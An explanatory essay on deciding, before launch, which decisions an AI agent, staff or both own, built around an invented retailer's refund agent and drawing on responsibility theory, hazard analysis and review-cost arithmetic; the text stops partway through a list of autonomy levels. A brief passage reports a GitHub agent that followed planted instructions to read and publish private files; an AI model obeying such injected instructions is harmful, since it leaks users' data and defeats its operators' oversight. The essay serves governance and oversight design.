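# Assigning decisions between AI agents and staff before deployment

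## What it means to own a decision

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as databases, payment services or email. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, shortlist job applicants and pay refunds. This work includes decisions that staff used to make, so a company that brings in an agent has to settle which of them the agent makes alone, which stay with a person, and which the two share. It can write the assignment down before launch or let the permissions an engineer grants determine it. Written assignments draw on older practices, including the responsibility charts that project managers use and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

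In an organization, owning a decision usually involves several roles, which different people can hold. For example, a manager can approve a payment, a colleague can veto it, a clerk makes it, and a director has to explain it afterwards. An AI agent can fill some of these roles but not all of them.

### Agents, tasks, actions and decisions

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this and lists common features instead: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, defines agents more briefly as systems that sense, decide and act. Traditional automation follows predefined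 rules and a chatbot mainly produces replies, whereas an agent works out what to do next and does it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome.

A *task* is a piece of work that someone hands over, such as dealing with the day's refund requests. An *action* is a single step the agent takes through a tool, such as issuing a payment. A *decision* is a choice that commits the organization to one course over others, such as whether to give a particular customer a refund. One task may contain hundreds of decisions. Refusing a refund is as much a decision as paying one, even though no money moves.

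The difference matters because software permissions control which actions a system can take, not who has the authority to decide on them. A payment tool will send £400 whether or not someone entitled to approve that amount has done so. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) separates correctness from authority because a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind write that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

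IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, what its tools and permissions let it do, from its *autonomy*, how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. Two agents with the same payment tool can differ greatly in autonomy if one follows a detailed procedure and the other weighs each case on its merits. IMDA also uses "authority" to mean action-space, which is unhelpful because being able to do something is different from having the right to decide it. Many of the problems in this field arise when the two differ.

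### The refund agent

The running example, including its figures, is invented. A retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and plans to have an agent handle them.

| Request | Number a day (invented) |
|---|---|
| Under £50 | 800 |
| £50 up to £150 | 90 |
| £150 to £500 | 80 |
| Above £500, or flagged for fraud | 30 |

The retailer employs three reviewers, staff who check what the agent proposes or does and can stop or change it. Each can check 40 requests a day carefully, so the team can check 120. Checking every request with the same care would take 25 reviewers. The team can cover the 110 requests in the two highest bands, but not the 90 in the band below as well, which would bring the total to 200.

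According to *Agentic AI and consumers*, businesses already use agents to process refunds, mostly within tight limits and with frequent escalation, which means passing a decision to a person when a stated condition arises. Even a decision on a £30 refund can depend on more than the amount. In an example from the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a refund agent has to take into account a customer's statutory rights over faulty goods, separate rights for customers who change their minds, and any longer returns period promised in the retailer's own terms.

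The retailer therefore sorts its refunds into *decision classes*, groups of decisions similar enough in subject, stakes and reversibility to have one owner and one set of rules. For each class it wants one of three outcomes: the agent decides, a person decides, or they share the decision under stated rules, as when the agent proposes and a reviewer approves. This scheme is coarser than some others. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, reports that recent research treats decision authority as a continuum, and IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing afterwards. But after a bad refund somebody will want to know who owned the decision, and a point on a continuum doesn't identify the owner. The drawback of the coarse scheme is that "shared" covers very different arrangements and means little until someone writes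 the rules.

### Four parts of ownership

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided an organization's decision process into initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring how the decision-makers perform and rewarding them accordingly). They wanted to explain why large corporations, professional partnerships and non-profits survive although the people who run them bear little of the financial result. They hypothesized that such organizations assign ratification and monitoring to different people from those who initiate and implement decisions.

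For assigning decisions to agents a slightly different division is handier:

- **Authority to decide** is the right to settle the matter on the organization's behalf. Whoever holds it is the *decision owner*, which may be a person or an agent.
- **Power to veto** is the right to stop a decision without the right to put another in its place.
- **Carrying out** is the work of putting the decision into effect.
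- **Answering for the result** falls to the *accountable person*, a named human, even where an agent decides.

When a customer asks for a refund on a £300 coat, the retailer could let a reviewer decide, let the fraud team block the payment, have the agent issue it, and require the head of customer service to answer for refunds of that size. IMDA describes a similar division of roles for a report-drafting system at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore. A use case owner answers for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house AI unit builds and monitors the agents, and staff must review and approve a draft before using it.

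Fama and Jensen's reasoning applies more strongly to an agent than to a manager, because a manager who bears none of the loss still has a job and a reputation to protect. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI systems with a scientist running simulations, who knows that today's conduct can affect their own future and behaves accordingly. When an AI system makes a mistake, the response comes from outside the system, and the process that chose the action is not itself held accountable. Fama and Jensen did accept that one party can reasonably hold every part of a decision when few people have the relevant knowledge, but the safeguard in that case is that the same party also bears the loss. An agent may have the knowledge but cannot bear the loss, so it needs a separate check, either before each decision or through later monitoring of a whole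 class of decisions.

Formal authority can also differ from real authority, a distinction that *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide on paper, while real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. If the reviewer of the £300 coat sees only a two-line summary and a recommendation, the agent has largely made the decision already. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the mismatch is among the staff. A company sets up a discount-approval agent based on the roles in its software, but in practice everyone relies on the judgement of someone with no formal authority in the system. The agent would follow documented policy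 but not the way the company actually decides.

A decision owner needs the means to decide, too. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, define *capacity* as the ability, within the time available, to work out what a decision rests on and how it might go wrong, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. They speak of a responsibility vacuum when a decision *D* has taken place and no entity *E* had both authority and capacity:

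Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E* ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

The condition tends to appear when decisions needing approval arrive at a rate *G* well above the rate *H* at which people can verify them. People then keep approving decisions without properly verifying them. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and it excludes reversible and low-stakes actions, so it may not apply to a £20 refund. But if the retailer required sign-off on all 200 requests of £50 or more, *G* would be 200 and *H* 120, and staff would approve some requests with little verification.

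### Four senses of responsibility

People who disagree about who was responsible for something are often answering different versions of the question. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a financial loss. The paper separates an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions from those of people and institutions. It also distinguishes four senses of "is responsible for", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

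| Sense | What it takes | Can an AI agent bear it? | Can anyone assign it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Tasks, legal duties or moral duties attach to the actor's role | Tasks only | Yes |
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the occurrence, though perhaps one of many | Yes | No |
| Legal liability | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and harm within the duty's scope | No | No |
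| Moral | The actor was a cause, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; blame also requires falling short of a duty or standard of care | No | No |

Suppose the agent recommends refusing the refund on the £300 coat because its instructions omit the retailer's extended returns period, and a reviewer approves the refusal based on the summary. The agent, the reviewer and the engineer who wrote the instructions are all causally responsible under Porter and colleagues' definition, which counts as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Legal liability excludes the agent, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another firm supplied the agent. Moral responsibility depends on what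 each person could have known and done, so a reviewer who never saw the returns policy has a fair defence.

Of the four senses of responsibility, only role-responsibility can be assigned before launch. People become causally responsible for an outcome only once they have helped cause it, and moral responsibility likewise depends on what they do. A contract can set duties in advance, but a claim arises only if someone breaches them and harm follows. An organization that "assigns responsibility" for an agent before launch is therefore assigning tasks and duties.

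Naming an accountable person beforehand is one more way of assigning role-responsibility. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the many meanings of accountability (one review it cites found 113 in 217 articles) and reports a minimal consensus that it is a relation in which one party must answer to another, after the fact, for how it performed. The first party gives an account, the two debate it, and the second passes judgement, perhaps with a sanction or a remedy. Only the duty to take part in that process can exist in advance. Naming an accountable person creates that duty, and organizations commonly record it in a RACI chart, which marks who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed for each activity.

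Porter and colleagues ask that a role-responsibility be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. Three reviewers told to check all 1,000 refunds have a duty they cannot achieve, and a target for requests closed per hour would conflict with it. When a responsibility is badly assigned, the person closest to the failure tends to be penalized. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. The driver had been negligent, but the engineering failures were also well documented.

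### Why the assignment comes first

In the coat example, an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events from the system's logs: the agent applied the standard returns period, the reviewer clicked approve, and the customer complained. But the investigator cannot tell from the logs which duty went undone, because that depends on what each person was supposed to do. The warehouse staff did not check the returns policy either, and nobody would blame them. The investigator needs to know whether the reviewer was meant to check the policy or only to look for signs of fraud, and whether anyone was meant to tell the engineers about the longer returns period. If nobody wrote this down beforehand, the investigator has to rely on the memories of people who now have an interest in the answer.

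*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents failures of AI agents in a series of case studies. It finds that responsibility for these failures is spread across owners, users and system designers. It does not resolve who was responsible, and it describes clarifying this as a central problem for safe deployment.

Assigning responsibilities before deployment affects how a failure is judged, even if the assignment is incomplete. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that judgements after a failure rest on the material people produced when they specified responsibilities beforehand. If that specification was incomplete for the deployment, the gap is itself a failure, and the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, is responsible for it. So if the retailer never assigned anyone to check refusals against the returns policy, the inquiry moves from the reviewer to whoever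 drew up the assignment. The paper also defends a strict form of answerability, in which someone owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of the principal's role, even if nobody was at fault. This is demanding, but owing an explanation is much less serious than deserving blame.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) holds that a record of delegation must show what the organization authorized, under what conditions, and what accountability it preserved at each step. "The agent handles refunds" fails that standard because it shows only that the task was delegated. A usable entry for the coat might read: "For refusals between £150 and £500, the agent proposes, a reviewer decides after checking the returns terms that applied on the date of purchase, and the head of customer service answers for all such decisions." The investigator can then ask whether the reviewer checked the terms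 and, if not, whether the screen showed them.

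## Listing the decisions an agent will meet

Before the retailer can write an entry like the one for the £300 coat, it needs to know which decisions require one. The *decision inventory* lists every class of decision that the agent or the staff around it will face, and what triggers each. The retailer chooses the owners once it has this list.

Listing an agent's decisions lets an organization assign each one separately, instead of labeling the whole agent "supervised" or "autonomous". The refund agent will meet a £20 request for a cracked mug and a £900 request with a fraud flag, and no single label suits both. Assigning a whole job, such as customer service, or a whole project, such as refund automation, is too broad for the same reason. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task,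 tool and policy.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who used AI systems at work in healthcare, finance and management. Radiologists kept the final say over what the software flagged, while bank staff had to explain loan refusals that an automated system had decided. The paper concludes that designers should ask where in a workflow an agent has autonomy, as well as how much it has. The systems in the study were diagnostic, underwriting and scheduling software, but a refund agent could easily work in both ways, recommending an answer on the coat and deciding alone on the mug.

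Single actions are too narrow a unit for listing decisions. If an agent handled 1,000 refunds a day and each took six tool calls, staff would have to approve 6,000 calls a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that oversight of individual actions is already showing strain. It cites data from the AI company Anthropic showing that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted their agents more often.

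### From workflow to classes

The work starts with someone following a sample of past refunds from the customer's first message to the payment. They ask the staff involved what they did, since practice may differ from the written procedure. They then mark each point at which the outcome could have been different, such as judging whether a torn lining is a fault or ordinary wear, and leave out steps like looking up an order number.

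The pattern in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) helps with the marking. It breaks any action that changes the state of a company into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional controls along the way. In a car factory, for example, a painted part arrives, a system judges whether the paint is defective, and the part moves on or comes off the line. One decision can also trigger another. Once someone has judged the coat faulty, someone has to choose between repair, replacement and refund, so a trace that records only "refund approved" omits a decision.

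Each decision then needs to be split into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four types and proposes that designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

| Stage | The £300 coat |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find the order, the photographs and the returns terms that applied on the date of purchase |
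| Analysing it | Judge whether the coat is faulty and which terms cover it |
| Selecting an option | Choose a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement or a refusal |
| Acting | Issue the payment and tell the customer |

In the coat failure, the mistake came at the gathering stage, because the agent's instructions omitted the extended returns period. The reviewer took part only in selecting the option, and an inventory with one line for "approve refund" would have hidden this. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the same four stages to decide where a human should stay involved, and gives the example of an AI system that does the analysis while a person makes the decision. Selecting and acting can also be separated, as in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), which contrasts a workflow that saves a model's reply as a draft email with one that sends it directly.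 The stages are a way to examine the work, and they won't always match the software, because a language model may analyse a request and choose an answer in a single output.

The next step is to group the decisions into classes by subject, stakes and reversibility. Staff and software must be able to tell which class a decision belongs to when it arises. A refund's amount is a workable boundary because it is known at the start, but "difficult cases" is not, because nobody knows which cases are difficult until someone has analysed them. Reversibility also determines how many repeated actions one entry can cover. *The Ineliminable Anchor* treats a complete cycle of editing, testing and retrying code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as one decision unit. That is reasonable when nothing outside the sandbox changes, but it would be a poor way to treat repeated attempts at a payment, because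 each attempt may move money.

Finally, each class needs a named trigger. This is often an event, such as a customer's request, but it can be a deadline or a running total. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes reviews that begin at fixed checkpoints, when the agent is uncertain, or when the system behaves unusually or its costs accumulate. Triggers that depend on the agent's uncertainty are the weakest, because an agent that is confident but wrong will not set them off.

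### Decisions that a first list leaves out

A list built from ordinary cases contains mostly ordinary decisions. Written designs have the same bias. Most cover only basic functions under normal conditions, according to IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to a method of finding hazards. For an agent, a first list is likely to omit:

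- exceptions, such as a customer who returned the coat two days late because of a stay in hospital
- how to read an unclear policy, for example whether "within 30 days" runs from the order or the delivery
- when to escalate, bearing in mind that each time the agent settles a case alone it has also decided not to escalate it
- when to stop, and who may restart the agent
- whether to retry after a tool fails
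- whether to carry on when small amounts add up
- changes to the agent itself, including its model, instructions and permissions.

Decisions whose effects add up are easy to overlook because no single case looks serious. Overpaying by £10 on each of a day's 800 smallest requests would cost the retailer £8,000 (invented figures). Decisions about the agent itself are also easy to overlook, because staff make them, often in another department, and they never appear in a trace of refund work. Yet one edit to the agent's instructions can change the answer to hundreds of requests.

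### Searching with hazard methods

Two methods from safety engineering help to find such decisions. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team divides a process into parts, states what each part should do, and applies a set of *guide words* to imagine how it could deviate. The parts can be steps in a procedure or clauses in a contract as well as equipment, and IEC expects them to be smaller where the risk is higher. Applied to the step "pay the refund that the customer is owed", the words produce results like these:

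| Guide word | Deviation | Decision it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No | The request stalls and nobody answers | When to hand a stalled case to a person |
| More | The payment service fails to respond, the agent tries again, and the customer receives the money twice | Whether to retry |
| Part of | The refund covers the coat but not its delivery charge | How to read the policy on delivery |
| Other than | The money goes to a different card | Whether to accept a change of payment details |
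| Before | Payment goes out ahead of the fraud check | Whether the agent may pay while a check is pending |
| Late | Payment misses the date the retailer promised | When a delay requires escalation |

Teams can add words to suit the subject if they choose them before the session. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" for reviewing safety decisions about advanced AI.

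System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which parts of a system interact badly although none has broken. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) take each *control action*, such as a command to brake, and ask when it would be hazardous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The answer must include a context, because automatic braking, for example, is necessary when an aircraft lands but dangerous during a normal take-off. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the ways a known action can be unsafe, and a team can still overlook an action or a context.

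For the action "issue refund", a hazard arises if the agent withholds money from a customer with a statutory right to it, pays when a colleague has already refunded the same order, or pays before the fraud check finishes. The agent can also go on issuing refunds for too long, by continuing after someone has noticed a fault. The method covers human commands as well. For example, asking when it would be hazardous for a manager to pause the agent shows that someone must decide what happens to the waiting requests.

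*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA by starting from the people affected, what each of them values, and how they could lose it. In the paper's example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a private medical appointment and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Colleagues also value prompt notice of changes, so sending no email would be a failure too. Refund customers also value privacy and prompt notice, so the acting stage of each refund includes deciding what to tell them and when.

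STPA is particularly useful for decisions about the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool for safety analysis, where the hazards included an unlogged model call, governing instructions that changed between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods on a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They found a named authority for widening deployment but none for narrowing it. Real companies may have one that they haven't made public, but the retailer can still easily make the same check. If its inventory includes the decision to raise the agent's payment limit, it should also include the decision to lower it.

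It is hard to say how much these methods add to an ordinary list. In *Responsibility Modelling for Civil Emergency Planning*, Sommerville, Storer and Lock (2008) drew diagrams of who held which duty in flood plans for Carlisle, in the north of England, and tested the information each duty needed with the words "never", "late", "early" and "inaccurate". Local planners had revised the plan after serious floods in 2005, yet the diagram of the revised version showed that no agency had the duty of collecting information about evacuees. This was an illustration based on documents, so it shows that the approach can catch a gap but not how many it misses. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would produce different lists. They also decided against HAZOP for their purpose, partly because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary. Some customers who request refunds are adversaries,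 which is a good reason to include the fraud team in the exercise.

### The refund agent's inventory

For the invented retailer, tracing the work and applying both methods gives ten classes.

| Decision class | What someone must decide | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Requests under £50 | Pay, pay in part, replace or refuse | A request in this band with no fraud flag |
| Requests of £50 up to £150 | The same | A request in this band with no fraud flag |
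| Requests of £150 to £500 | The same | A request in this band with no fraud flag |
| Requests above £500 or flagged for fraud | The same | The amount or the flag |
| Exceptions and unclear policy | Whether to depart from the terms, or which reading to apply | The terms do not fit the case or allow two readings |
| Retries | Whether to attempt a payment again | The payment service reports an error or fails to respond |
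| Cumulative totals | Whether to go on paying | Refunds to one customer, or by the agent in one day, reach a set sum |
| Escalation | Whether to pass a case to a person, and to whom | Missing information, a customer's request for a person, or a deadline |
| Pausing and restarting | Whether the agent should be running | A suspected fault or an unusual pattern of refunds |
| Changes to the agent | Whether to alter its model, instructions, tools or limits | A proposal from staff or an update from a supplier |

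All 1,000 daily requests start in one of the first four rows. The other classes come up while a request is being handled, so a £30 request under an unclear clause belongs to two classes. The retailer needs a rule for such overlaps, and the simplest is to apply the stricter arrangement. Payments and refusals share a class because nobody knows at the outset whether a request will be paid or refused, but the rules for a class can treat refusals separately, as in the coat entry.

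### Agents that plan their own steps

An agent works out its own steps, so a list based on how staff do the job may include steps the agent never takes and omit ones it invents. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument about household robots in *ARGOS*. Traditional hazard analysis begins with a finite list of functions, but a robot that follows open-ended instructions has no such list. If a child runs in front of a robot carrying hot soup, an emergency stop avoids the collision but may spill the soup on the child.

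Their alternative is to reason from attributes, such as a child's unpredictable movement and a liquid's tendency to spill. Their system generated 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations, and both human and AI judges preferred its results to those of simpler prompting methods. But experts had to compile the rule base that supplies the attributes, so the method still requires someone to make a list, although a shorter one that covers far more cases.

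The inventory can class decisions by their effects on the world. The refund agent could plan its work in many ways, but its tools limit what it can change. It can move money, send a message, alter an order record, or do nothing and leave the customer waiting. A £300 refund belongs to the same class however the agent decided on it. Emergency planners also can't foresee every case. Sommerville and colleagues note that emergency plans set out duties instead of detailed steps because emergencies are unpredictable.

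Listing decisions in advance works much better for a narrow agent than a general one. Doshi and colleagues consider only task-specific agents because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for anything broader. If the retailer gave its refund agent a web browser and the ability to run code, the possible effects would be too varied to list usefully.

The inventory names a *default owner*, a person who decides cases that still fit no class until the retailer adds a class for them. The agent holds each case until that person decides. Without a default owner, an agent with the right tool would treat any unlisted case as permitted. The retailer might choose the duty manager in customer service, with a deputy and a time limit, since withholding a refund can do harm. If dozens of unlisted cases arrive every day, the inventory needs more classes.

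Some failures would get past both measures, because each action can belong to a listed class while the combination does damage. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is named for this problem. Doshi and colleagues mention an agent on the software platform GitHub that followed planted instructions to read private files and then publish them. An inventory that listed reading and publishing separately would not have revealed the danger. The class for cumulative totals covers sums of money but not a sequence of actions like this one.

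Having a default owner also helps only if a person or software recognizes that a case is unlisted. Suppose a widow asks for a refund on a £40 order that her late husband placed. If the agent treats this as an ordinary request under £50, the duty manager will never hear about it.

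## Choosing whether the agent, a person or both decide

The retailer has to choose whether the agent, a person, or both under stated rules will own each of the ten decision classes on its list. Nearly all published schemes for making this choice are based partly on how bad a mistake would be. They differ in their other criteria, such as whether the facts determine the answer, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether a person could realistically check it.

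### Ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. *Ambiguity* is the extent to which the data leave the answer open. *Risk* is the damage a wrong decision would do, including how hard it would be to reverse. Combining the two gives four types of decision, which the paper illustrates with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents at work in early 2026.

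| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a human process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within guardrails, people handle exceptions, and a human risk owner can change the system | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the problem together, and people monitor the results | Drafting campaign ideas |
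| Strategic | High | High | Executives lead, and AI analyses and recommends | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

In this scheme, high risk alone does not rule out letting the AI decide. One New Zealand's agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, and the company decided that clear guardrails were enough to let it automate actions such as plan upgrades. It concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it.

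One of the company's constraints is that it must never get a price wrong for a customer, and it uses this rule to work out which customer interactions to automate and which need a person. Staff can apply an absolute rule like this without estimating probabilities, because they can tell whether an interaction involves a price. The retailer could adopt a similar rule that a refund must never go to a card other than the one used for the purchase.

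The researchers also divide each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the choice, which includes all four of Parasuraman and colleagues' stages. Learning means monitoring the outcomes and changing the system in response. An agent can therefore be responsible for acting on a £20 mug return while people decide how generous the returns policy should be (framing) and whether the agent is applying it too strictly (learning). The mistake over the £300 coat began in the agent's instructions, which are part of framing.

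For routine decisions, the researchers would automate the learning as well, with a person watching. The retailer should be careful about copying this, because an agent that adjusts its own refund rules is making a decision in a different class, "changes to the agent". One New Zealand gives every agent a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes and its learning. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance leader in the AI team looked after it day to day. The company also tries each agent on a small group before extending it.

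The matrix is less helpful for a case like the widow's £40 request. The request is ambiguous and involves little money, so it counts as exploratory, a type in which people can correct mistakes before they do harm. A marketing team can correct a draft advertisement before anyone else reads it, but nobody can do that with a refusal that goes straight to a grieving customer. The retailer would have to treat the request as riskier than the amount suggests, or hold the reply until someone has read it.

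The evidence behind the matrix is also limited. It consists of executives' accounts, and MIT CISR describes one company in detail using material that the company approved. MIT CISR did not compare companies that follow the matrix with companies that divide decisions differently. The matrix sensibly summarizes how some large companies think about the problem, but nobody has shown that following it leads to better decisions.

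### Impact, likelihood and the chance to check

IMDA's framework for agentic AI treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists factors for each. The first version dates from January 2026. Version 1.5 added more than ten case studies that May, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann.

| Factors that raise the impact of a failure | Factors that raise its likelihood |
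|---|---|
| The work tolerates little error | The agent chooses its own steps |
| The agent can see sensitive data | The task takes many steps or close analysis |
| It can send data to outside systems or disrupt them | It reads material from outside, which may contain planted instructions |
| It can change records as well as read them | Another firm supplies or runs it |
| Its changes are hard to undo | Several agents interact |

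The refund agent would score high on several of these. It moves money, holds customers' details, and reads messages from strangers, a few of whom want to deceive it. IMDA counts the agent's autonomy among the causes of failure, so giving the agent more freedom changes the score. The retailer therefore has to score the decision about the coat under each arrangement it is considering before it chooses who decides.

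The framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software and replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
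| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the employee who asked has confirmed, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | The agent diagnoses and proposes, and an engineer approves |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | People only |

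Asking whether a person can review the decision is a useful addition to severity and reversibility, because an organization can easily write "a human approves" beside a dangerous action when no human could follow what the agent did in the time available. If nobody can check a severe decision, the organization can only keep it away from the agent or narrow what the agent may do. Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. The case study shows that a company can run on these tiers, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show whether Dayos drew the boundaries in the right places.

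The general guidance is hard to apply to payments. IMDA lists making a payment among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Taken literally, this would send the retailer's reviewers every refund, even one for a £5 mug. IMDA also accepts that people cannot oversee everything an agent does at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, but it does not explain how to choose that amount.

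### When review is worth its cost

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *a* be the agent's error rate when it decides alone, *r* the error rate after a person has reviewed its decisions, *L* the loss from one error, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss on each decision is *aL*. With review it is *rL*, plus the cost *c*. Review therefore pays when *aL* is greater than *rL* + *c*, which rearranges to:

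(*a* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose the retailer tests the agent on past requests and finds that it gets 2.5% wrong, that review cuts this by 2 percentage points to 0.5%, and that each review costs £1 (all figures are invented). If an error loses the whole refund, review saves money on average when the refund is more than £1 ÷ 0.02, or £50.

| Refund | Expected loss, agent alone | Expected loss after review, plus £1 | Does review pay? |
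|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £0.50 | £1.10 | No |
| £50 | £1.25 | £1.25 | Breaks even |
| £100 | £2.50 | £1.50 | Yes |
| £300 | £7.50 | £2.50 | Yes |

If the agent decides the 800 smallest requests alone, it will make about 20 mistakes a day. If those refunds average £20, the mistakes cost £400. Reviewing all 800 requests would prevent 16 of the mistakes and save £320, but the reviews would cost £800.

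A line at £50 also sends 200 requests a day to a team that can check only 120. One more check adds £1 in cost while reviewers have time to spare, but after 120 checks the retailer has to hire. If a new reviewer costs £120 a day (an invented figure) and checks 40 requests, each extra check costs £3 and the line rises to £150. On these figures, it makes sense for the existing team to review all 110 requests in the two highest bands and use its ten remaining checks on the £50 to £150 band, but hiring more people for that band isn't worth the cost.

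The result depends heavily on *r*, which the retailer has to measure with its own reviewers at their normal workload. If they leave 1.5% of decisions wrong instead of 0.5%, the line doubles from £50 to £100.

The formula treats every mistake as a known sum of money, but some mistakes are easier to put right than others. The retailer can reverse a wrongful refusal when the customer complains, whereas it will struggle to recover a mistaken refund from someone who has already spent it. *L* also has to include what the customer loses. Wrongly refusing a £40 refund leaves the retailer £40 better off, so the formula treats the mistake as a gain if *L* counts only the retailer's money.

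Rare, large losses can change who should decide. Suppose the agent sends a customer's address to an abusive former partner in one request in 20,000, and the retailer puts the harm at £50,000. This adds £2.50 to the expected loss per request. A review that caught four in five such mistakes would save £2 per request on average, so it would be worth its cost even on a £5 refund. Yet a trial of 2,000 requests would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Someone therefore has to identify failures like this beforehand, using methods such as HAZOP and STPA, rather than rely on the measured error rate.

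Averages can also hide unfairness. The agent's 2.5% could be 1% for 90% of customers and 16% for the rest, who perhaps write in a second language. In *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding whether an organization is ready to deploy an agent, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) warn that an overall accuracy score can obscure a small set of unacceptable errors. They also want results broken down by affected customer group. The retailer should calculate *a* for each group it can identify and ask whether it would defend the worst figure in public.

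Finally, the formula values each case separately, although an agent that misreads a clause will misread it every time. If the agent overpays every small refund by £10, a reviewer who corrects one of them saves £10, but a reviewer who reports the pattern can save most of the £8,000 a day. The first few checks in a class are therefore worth far more than the formula estimates, and later checks are worth less. Dayos's fortnightly audits are a cheap way to make those first checks. The retailer should review a sample even where reviewing every request would waste money.

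### Scales of independence

The formula compares full review with no review, but many arrangements fall between the two. Researchers have long placed these arrangements on numbered scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea vehicles, and uses a more recent scale to rate agents.

That scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. Each of their five levels describes a role for the user:

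1. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks.
3. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
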